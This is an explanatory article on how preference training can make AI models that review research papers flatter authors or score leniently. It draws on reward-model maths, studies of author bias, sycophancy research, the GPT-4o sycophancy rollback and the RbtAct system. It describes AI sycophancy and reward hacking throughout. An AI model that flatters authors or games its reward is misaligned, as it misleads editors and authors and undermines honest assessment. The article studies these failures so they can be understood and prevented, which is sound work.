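# AI models trained to review research papers: how preference training can teach them to flatter authors

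## What is a review model, and how is it trained on preferences?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a conference or journal publishes them. A review model is a language model that writes these reviews. Some research groups train a model specifically for reviewing, while many people ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude to review a paper. In both cases the model has usually gone through preference training, which makes it more likely to produce outputs that a person, another model or a rule has ranked or scored higher. People tend to like praise, and authors tend to like reviews that recommend acceptance, so a model that learns from what people like in a review might learn to flatter.

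Most research on review models concerns computer science, especially machine learning. Conferences in that field review whole papers, not abstracts, and can carry as much prestige as journals. Some also publish their reviews, which developers can use as training data.

### What a review contains and who reads it

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a fairly typical review form, which its handbook describes (NeurIPS, 2026). The reviewer first writes a summary of the paper that the authors should broadly agree with. The reviewer then describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses in quality, clarity, significance and originality, and marks each of the four from 1 to 4. The reviewer also asks the authors questions, ideally three to five, whose answers could change the verdict. Finally, the reviewer gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and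 a confidence score for how sure they are. A review point is a single self-contained criticism, question or remark in a review.

The most important reader of a review is the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. At a journal, an editor does this. The other reviewers and the authors also read the review. The authors may respond to each review with a rebuttal of up to 10,000 characters, and the reviewer can then revise the score.

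The area chair needs to know whether the paper is sound, while the authors need to know what to fix and would also like the paper accepted. NeurIPS asks for reviews that are useful to everybody, and it asks reviewers to be gentle because the author may be a first-year student who has never submitted to a conference. This request is about wording, so a kind review can still recommend rejection. Teaching a model to word its reviews kindly is a problem only if the kindness also affects the score or which flaws the model mentions.

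### From pretraining to preferences

Training usually has three stages. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a review, but it doesn't reliably produce reviews in the form a conference wants.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give a model papers and train it to reproduce the reviews people wrote of them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built this way. One of them, OpenReviewer, is a Llama model with eight billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Part of the motive was that models guided only by a prompt tended to write generic and overly positive feedback. SFT mostly teaches style and structure, and unless developers filter the examples, the model is trained to imitate lazy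 reviews as much as careful ones.

Preference training adds the missing comparison between reviews. A person or an automated judge compares two or more reviews of the same paper and marks one as better, and training makes the model more likely to write reviews like that one.

A chatbot that has never seen a reviewing dataset has also been through preference training. Its vendor's annotators compared answers to everyday requests and marked the ones they preferred. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes this process for a general audience. When an off-the-shelf model writes a generous review, this training may be responsible, even though none of it was about reviewing, or the cause may be something else. Finding out requires comparing the model before and after preference training, which few studies do.

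### Turning preferences into a reward

The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, give as the basis for the methods below. Let $x$ be a paper, $y_w$ the review that won a comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Each review has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers the first to the second is

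$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 about 95%. A reward model is a network that developers train to output $r$, by adjusting it until the comparisons in the data become as probable as possible.

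The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every review of a paper leaves them all unchanged, so a reward is not an absolute mark. The formula also doesn't include whether a review is correct. Reviews earn reward for whatever the judges prefer, whether that is correctness or length.

People sometimes rate a review higher just because it is longer. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher quality ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information. In their own data from ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This is weaker evidence than the padding experiment because it is only a correlation,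 and longer reviews may often be better.

### The KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, developers train the review model to write reviews that score well, but they also charge it for moving away from where it started. The quantity to maximise is the average, over papers and over the reviews that the model writes for them, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

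Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes review $y$ for paper $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally the model produced by SFT. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference and gives the KL penalty its name. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the model is penalized for moving.

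The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation fitted to a limited set of comparisons. A review very unlike the ones compared may score high for reasons unrelated to its quality, and a model in training will tend to find such reviews. This is usually called reward hacking.

How much $\beta$ matters is easiest to see from the exact solution, which Liu and colleagues also give. The best possible model under this objective is

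$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two reviews of one paper were equally likely before training and one has a reward higher by 1, that review ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. So when $\beta$ is small, a mild but consistent preference among the judges for, say, warm openings can lead the model to open almost every review warmly.

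The solution also contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A large $\beta$ limits drift in every direction, so if the SFT model was already too generous, the penalty helps keep it that way.

### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The idea is to turn the exact solution around, so that the reward appears as $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models plus a term that depends only on the paper. Two reviews of the same paper share that last term, and it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs of reviews:

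$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over all the pairs. In words: for each pair, work out how much more likely the model has become to write the winning review, compared with its starting point, and do the same for the losing one. The loss falls as the first pulls ahead of the second. At the outset the model and the reference are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

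DPO is stable and takes little compute. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, so the result depends heavily on those pairs. If the preferred review is also the kinder one in most of them, nothing in the loss separates quality from kindness.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lets the model write new reviews during training. It is a form of reinforcement learning, and several of the review models in the survey by Wu and colleagues use it. One round goes like this:

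1. The model writes several reviews of the same paper, say four.
2. A reward model, a judge model (a language model that grades reviews) or a fixed rule scores each one. Suppose the scores are 2, 4, 4 and 6.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, which is 4, and in the standard version divides by the standard deviation, which is 1.41. The reviews now stand at −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.
4. It adjusts the model so that the reviews above zero become more likely and those below zero less likely. A cap limits the size of each step, and usually there is a KL penalty too.

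The older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group average does that job.

The division in step 3 can magnify small differences between scores. If the four scores had been 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1, the last review would end up at 1.73, higher than the review that scored a 6 in the first example. So when the reviews of a paper are otherwise about equally good, any small feature that raises a review's score is reinforced as strongly as a large improvement in quality would be.

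### What earns the reward

None of this settles which review is better. That depends on the signal, and developers have used three kinds. Take a single review point: "The authors tuned their own method for twice as long as the baseline." (A baseline is the existing method that a paper compares itself with.)

Developers can judge a review comment by reading the rebuttal to see whether the authors accepted the point, promised a change or disputed it. RbtAct and GoodPoint, two systems that Wu and colleagues describe, use author responses in this way. For example, a comment about a baseline earns reward if the authors reply that they will rerun it.

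Training can also reward a point in the model's review if a human reviewer of the same paper raised it too, or if a judge model gives it a high grade. Systems such as Remor and ReviewRL use rewards that combine several measures of this general sort.

The remaining option is to reward correctness, so the point about tuning earns reward if the authors did tune their own method for twice as long. This is the hardest option to arrange, because somebody has to know whether the point is true. One way around this is to plant an error in a sound paper and see whether the review finds it. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on that principle in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, though they used it to test a reviewing system rather than to train one.

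The three signals often agree. When an author concedes a damaging point, that is decent evidence that the point is right, since conceding it hurts their case. But if the complaint about tuning is true, the authors deny it, and no human reviewer noticed the problem, only a correctness signal rewards the complaint. A request for one more easy experiment, which the authors gladly run and two human reviewers also wanted, does well on the first two signals even if the experiment is pointless.

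### Sycophancy and leniency

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Leniency means scoring papers higher or criticising them less than a stated reference, such as the same papers' human reviewers.

A reviewer who gives a paper 5 out of 6 when its author is listening, but 3 when an area chair asks about it in private, is sycophantic. A reviewer who gives nearly every paper a 5, whoever is asking, is lenient. Leniency need not involve any wish to please, since the reviewer may have missed the flaws or may think that 5 means "average". A researcher can detect leniency just by comparing the reviewer's scores with the reference scores, but detecting sycophancy requires having the same paper reviewed while varying who is listening or what the listener hopes to hear.

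In Verma's experiment, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, following the conference's instructions to reviewers. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. The conference had accepted under 25% of its submissions. This looks like leniency, although the 25% covers all submissions and the 137 papers may have been stronger than average. It is not yet evidence of sycophancy, because the prompts set no friendly tone and the experiment did not vary the audience. Verma links the generosity to the tolerance and benevolence that preference training instils. This may be right, but comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training produced the generosity.

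Gary King, a Harvard political scientist, argues that the flattery in peer review comes mainly from humans. He told Times Higher Education, in *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, that people in peer review try not to offend each other and that AI "takes away that sycophancy".

### AI reviewing at conferences in 2026

Conferences have more papers than they can comfortably review. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. ICLR (2026), another big machine learning conference, reports 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews for 2026. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000 in a social media post.

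Reviewers use AI whether or not the rules allow it. ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using language models at all and let others use them to understand papers and polish their text, but not to judge. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway. The true share may well be higher. A commercial detector of AI text, which the researchers ran on a sample of reviews, classed only 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, and 37.0% where the looser policy applied. These figures are rough because detectors can mistake a polished human review for an AI one. ICML also rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers who had written them broke rules they had agreed to, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

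The choice of policy barely affected the scores. Among papers that the organisers assigned at random, the average was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy. This is mildly reassuring about AI as a writing aid, but it is weak evidence about a review model that sets the score itself, because most reviewers who used a model reported using it to edit their own text or to understand the paper.

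AAAI, a general AI conference, officially added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 edition. Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, report that generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews did not include scores or replace any human reviewers. In a survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead on spotting technical errors. They also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Authors rated the two kinds of review further apart than programme committee members did.

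Other conferences are more cautious. NeurIPS (2026) designed an experiment that assigns consenting reviewers either no AI help or one of two kinds of AI help for each paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited help, but reviewers must disclose it and submit the assessment they wrote themselves.

Some AI reviews go only to a paper's authors. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) offered authors free feedback from a Gemini-based tool before the 2027 deadline. The supporting evidence comes from earlier trials. At STOC, a theory conference, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. The second figure is closer to a test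 of correctness, but both are self-reported.

Ratings like these could also be used as training data. The AAAI survey alone collected 575 responses from authors about AI reviews and 2,500 about human reviews, and a developer who wanted a review model that authors like could start with those responses.

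## Why would preference training make a reviewer flatter authors?

The argument has three premises: people who rate reviews favour the ones that praise the paper, a reward built from their ratings therefore favours praise, and training against that reward produces more flattery than the raters' mild preference would suggest. There is good evidence that authors favour praise of their own papers, but much less evidence that anyone else does. Reward models pick up such preferences unevenly. Optimisation can be shown mathematically to enlarge these preferences, but by the same mathematics it can also make a model less flattering.

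### How authors rate reviews of their own papers

For *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked volunteers to rate reviews from NeurIPS 2022. In total, 7,740 people submitted 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. Of these people, 3,429 were authors rating the reviews of their own submissions, 2,395 were reviewers rating the other reviews of a paper they had reviewed, and 493 were area chairs. The remaining 1,423 knew the field but had played no part in reviewing the paper.

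Everyone gave each review an overall mark from 1 to 7. They also rated, from −2 to 2, how far they agreed that the review showed an understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its claims and gave constructive feedback. They did this after the authors had seen their reviews but before the conference announced its decisions.

Authors gave higher marks to reviews that were kinder to their paper, while the other groups showed no strong trend of this sort. That alone proves little. For example, authors of weak papers might get more rejections and also be grumpier raters. So the researchers looked for pairs of reviews in which one recommended at least a weak accept and the other a weak reject or worse, and which were otherwise as alike as possible. Each pair had to meet these conditions:

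- The same author rated both reviews, and both were about the same paper. This removes differences between harsh and generous authors, and between good and bad papers.
- The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, because length affects ratings too.
- At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average marks for the two reviews were within a point of each other. This is a stand-in for the true quality of the reviews, which nobody knows.

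Authors tend to rate a review of their own paper higher when it recommends acceptance, a tendency called author-outcome bias. In the 418 qualifying pairs of accepting and rejecting reviews, authors rated the rejecting review 1.4 points lower on average. The effect size, which is the chance that an author rates the accepting review higher (counting ties as half), was 0.82. Without bias it would be 0.5.

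Authors' answers to the narrower questions were biased too. On a five-point scale, accepting reviews scored 1.28 points higher for supporting their claims and 1.12 points higher for understanding the paper. So a developer probably can't avoid the bias by asking authors a more specific question than "was this a good review?"

Because nobody randomised the recommendations, the comparison can't show whether authors disliked the recommendation to reject or something that may come with it, such as a longer list of weaknesses or a colder tone. The control for quality is also rough, because it allows a gap of a point and the raters were inconsistent. When two people rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better around 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings.

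Authors also know their own paper best. An author may notice that a rejecting reviewer misread a proof when the outside raters missed it. This very likely explains some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if rejecting reviewers misread papers far more often than accepting ones do, and in ways that outside raters can't see.

The raters were volunteers, and their ratings had no consequences. If ratings were used to train a real review model, authors might rate more carefully, or they might be more tempted to give harsh reviews low ratings.

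### Padding and support

The padding experiment mentioned earlier, from the same project, was a randomised trial, so it provides better evidence about causes, although it was about length. Goldberg and colleagues took one review of each of ten papers and padded it by repeating the form's headings, copying in the paper's abstract and restating the summary in other sections. This increased the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding useful content. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs who had not seen the originals to receive either the short or the long version.

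The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. The difference was largest on coverage, at 0.83 points on the five-point scale, even though the padding covered nothing new. The trial shows that experienced researchers reward at least one feature that adds nothing to a review, though padding isn't flattery. The trial used only ten reviews and no authors took part, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

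Outside peer review, people also prefer replies that support them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

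Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so telling raters to reward honesty may not help much.

One of the experiments also made the replies either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have valued the support itself more than the tone. If reviews work the same way, making a review model sound drier will not remove the incentive to recommend acceptance.

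These results may not carry over to paper reviews. The experiments had no neutral condition, so participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked support. A quarrel with a friend is also very different from a research paper, whose author may be glad to hear about an error before publication.

### Do reward models learn to pay for praise?

Ratings change a model only through the reward, which either comes from a separate reward model or, as in DPO, is implicit in the preference pairs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is usually cited for the idea that this makes models sycophantic. They trace the suspicion to a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

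The first experiment in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" resembles reviewing. The researchers gave five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta a maths solution, an argument or a poem and asked for feedback, then asked again with a remark such as "I wrote the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged which feedback was more positive. The chatbots were often more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. The text hadn't changed, so the shift in feedback shows sycophancy rather than general leniency.

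Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences could be responsible, using 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train chatbots. GPT-4 described each pair of responses in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model used these features to predict which response people had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on comparisons it wasn't trained on, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

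Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of preference. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.24.

The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a truthful reply that corrected them. When the truthful reply was a bare correction, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time. When the truthful reply explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still did so 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.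 For a review model, the result suggests that a criticism with reasons has a decent chance of outscoring flattery, unless the point is hard to check.

Later studies found that reward models differ widely in how easily a user's suggestion sways them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. For the questions that each model got right, the paper measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%. One model's rate was 12% on one set of questions and 51% on another, so a low rate on general questions is weak evidence of how a reward model would treat a review.

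*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges. The models preferred agreeable responses about as strongly as the humans did, so they seem to have copied this preference fairly faithfully. Their preference for jargon and vague statements was considerably stronger than the humans', which is also worrying for reviewing because jargon can make an empty criticism sound expert.

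Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested directly whether reward models score agreement above correction. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons.) They wrote prompts in which a user stated a false belief, generated 64 responses to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, though corrections scored higher on the majority.

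It probably matters who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Raters tend to like answers that match their own beliefs, and people who state a mistaken belief in a prompt usually hold it. In peer review, an author who rates a review of their own paper is in this position. The NeurIPS ratings fit the conjecture, because authors favoured reviews that recommended acceptance and the other groups showed no strong trend. Models trained on authors' replies also depend on the judgement of the person under review, although a reply differs from a rating.

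### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Suppose now that the reward does contain a small bonus for praise. How much flattery this produces follows from the exact solution given earlier, which a short derivation explains. For a single paper, the average reward minus the KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right],$$

and because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

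$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term with $Z$ doesn't depend on the trained model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

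If two reviews were equally likely before training, the odds of the trained model writing the first instead of the second are $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a rater prefers the first are $e^{r_1-r_2}$. The model's odds are therefore the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is the tenth power when $\beta = 0.1$.

In an invented example, a paper has a serious flaw, and raters value a critical review of it at 1.0. They value a flattering review at only 0.5 on its merits, but their liking for praise adds a bonus of 0.8, for a total of 1.3. The raters pick the flattering review only 57% of the time, which is odds of 1.35 to 1. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 20 to 1, so the trained model writes the flattering review 95% of the time. Without the bonus, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

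The table adds a smaller bonus and a stronger KL penalty. In every case the model writes each review half the time before training.

| Bonus for praise | Raters pick the flattering review | Trained model writes it, $\beta = 0.3$ | Trained model writes it, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 42% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 95% |

When raters give the flattering review a bonus of 0.4, they still slightly prefer the critical one, so training reduces flattery from 50% to 27%. A developer comparing the model before and after training would see an improvement. But the trained model flatters about 40 times as often as it would have with unbiased raters. Whether preference training "causes" flattery here depends on whether you compare the trained model with the untrained one or with one trained by unbiased raters.

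Author-outcome bias would push the model more strongly than anything in the table. If authors chose the accepting review over a similar rejecting one 82% of the time, the odds would be about 4.6 to 1, and the model could recommend acceptance 95% of the time even under the much heavier penalty of $\beta = 0.5$. This is only a rough illustration, since authors at NeurIPS scored the reviews separately instead of choosing between them.

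### What decides the direction

Real models can write many different reviews of each kind. Shapira and colleagues extend the result to this case. Let $p$ be the share of flattering reviews before training and $p^*$ the share afterwards. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the flattering reviews that the starting model writes, and $m_0$ the same average over its other reviews. Then

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

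(Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so in their paper a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.)

The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost never flatters or almost always does. In the first case, the reward has little flattery to amplify, although a strong enough reward can still make a rare behaviour common, because $m_1$ may be very large.

The sign depends on whether $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. When the penalty is heavy, this depends on which kind of review has the higher average reward. When the penalty is light, the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring reviews, so the sign can change.

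Suppose every critical review gets a reward of 1.0, while nine in ten flattering reviews get 0.5 and the tenth, which is unusually well written, gets 1.5. Flattering reviews then average 0.6. If the model starts with an even split between critical and flattering reviews, gentle training with $\beta = 1$ reduces flattery to 42%. Stronger training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 94%, because the model learns to write the unusually well-written kind of flattering review. So a test with gentle training doesn't guarantee that stronger training is safe.

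The formula describes an ideal optimum that actual training only approximates, so Shapira and colleagues tried a simpler form of optimisation, best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. They divided their prompts by whether the reward models scored agreement or correction higher. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it came from.

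Sharma and colleagues had earlier found similarly mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N sampling made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot's feedback on a text depended more and more on whether the user liked the text. Of the behaviours they measured, giving feedback is the most like reviewing.

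### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users soon found the model too flattering. The company changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

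OpenAI gave a longer account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

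This fits the mathematics well. If one part of the reward favours correction and another favours agreement, a modest change in their weights can reverse the sign of the total, as raising the bonus from 0.4 to 0.8 does in the table. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from this episode what effect the thumbs ratings had on their own.

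The OpenAI case also shows how a developer can miss sycophancy. The company had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. A developer who trained a review model on authors' ratings and then checked it by asking authors whether they liked the reviews would run the same risk.

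### Flattery without biased raters

A model can also become sycophantic for reasons unrelated to what its raters prefer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, saved at different points in training. They recorded how a user's wrong suggestion affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

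A suggestion included with the question already influenced models that had only been through pretraining. These models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Models mostly learned later in training to abandon an answer after a user objected, and this had begun by the SFT stage, before any preference training. DPO then reduced this behaviour in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models, so the same training method can push in opposite directions. The tests used single-letter answers from fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about the content of a long review.

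In OLMo 3, a newer model family, sycophancy emerged at the DPO stage. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected responses, and all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples from the training data had only a weak effect. As their title indicates, a model can pick up sycophancy from a "teacher" model through data that look neutral. So a review model trained on another chatbot's reviews might learn to flatter from that chatbot, even if no rater rewarded flattery.

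### Raters also reward accuracy

The main objection to this argument is that people want reviews, and answers generally, to be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large sets of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses supported the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the biggest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a preference for correct agreement. In reviewing, an example would be a rater who likes a favourable review of a paper that deserves one.

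There is a little evidence that people who rate reviews can also recognise accuracy. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which researchers planted known flaws in a fictitious medical manuscript and sent it out for review. Editors then rated the reviews, apparently without a list of the flaws, judging by Goldberg and colleagues' summary. Their ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported.

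The reward can also favour accuracy on average when flattering reviews win most comparisons, because the reward model has to fit the size of each majority as well as its direction. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the average gap in reward depends on the average log-odds of their preferences. For example, 55% of raters might prefer the flattering review in each of nine comparisons, while 99% prefer the critical review in a tenth because it has found a fatal error. The average log-odds of preferring the flattering review are then −0.28, so the reward favours criticism on average. Raters who react strongly to serious errors could therefore outweigh a mild preference for praise, provided they can tell when an error is serious.

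Preference training can teach a reviewer to flatter more easily in some parts of a review than in others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often chatbots praised a user's work more than it deserved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning, but in 1.3% about economics questions with known answers and 0.3% about chemistry. On moral reasoning, the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Most of the excess praise was for the quality of the user's answer, and compliments about the user as a person were less common.

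These were finished models, so the numbers don't show which stage of training was responsible. If the pattern extends to papers, flattery should be worst in judgements of originality and significance, where a rater has no answer to check against, and mildest in judgements of whether an equation is correct.

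## What do models learn when authors' replies are the training signal?

Training on authors' replies, as in RbtAct and GoodPoint, lets authors directly influence what a review model learns. Both 2026 systems write criticism, questions and suggestions without a score, so they can't flatter authors by praising or overrating a paper. But they might learn to pick criticism that authors find easy to accept, and to leave out criticism that threatens a paper's main claim. Some of the results are consistent with this concern, though neither project tested it directly.

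### How RbtAct ranks criticism

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RbtAct*, wanted AI comments to be more actionable, meaning that they tell authors clearly what to do. (Several of them also wrote the survey of review models cited earlier.) They used papers, reviews and replies from ICLR 2024 and built their training data in five steps:

1. They took the weaknesses and questions from each review and split them into single review points, with GPT-5's help where the reviewer hadn't numbered them.
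2. They matched each point to the passage of the reply that answers it, and dropped points without a confident match. This left 75,542 points about 4,825 papers.
3. GPT-5 gave each point one of seven topics: experiments, evaluation, reproducibility, novelty, theory, writing or presentation.
4. GPT-5 also sorted each reply into one of five classes, according to how much the authors changed. Its labels agreed with human labels 89% of the time.
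5. They paired up points about the same paper and the same topic whose replies fell into different classes. The point that led to more change became the preferred one.

The table lists the classes from most to least preferred, with invented examples.

| Authors' reply | Example | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Revision performed | "The new experiment is now in Section 5." | 44.3% |
| Specific plan | "The final version will include this experiment." | 10.0% |
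| Vague promise | "We will strengthen the experiments." | 2.7% |
| Defence without change | "Our experiments already show this." | 41.1% |
| Deflection | "That question belongs in a different paper." | 1.8% |

This produced 21,822 preference pairs. In 78% of them, the authors had made or promised a change in response to the preferred point, but had deflected the rejected point or defended their work against it.

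The model is a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 13,300 human review points, then applied DPO to the pairs. It reads a whole paper and writes one comment on a topic the user provides.

### What preference training changed

Three experienced reviewers rated comments from nine systems on 50 papers, using a scale from 1 to 5. A comment counts as grounded if the paper supports it. GPT-5-chat, a general-purpose OpenAI model, received only a prompt.

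| Human rating | RbtAct | SFT only | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 3.46 | 3.28 | 3.38 |
| Groundedness | 4.30 | 4.16 | 4.35 |
| Helpfulness | 4.26 | 4.24 | 4.47 |

The comparison with the SFT model matters most because it shows the same model before and after preference training. DPO raised actionability by 0.18 points, and a significance test suggests this was not chance (p = 0.018). RbtAct's lead over GPT-5-chat in actionability could easily be chance (p = 0.28), while GPT-5-chat's lead in helpfulness probably isn't (p = 0.03).

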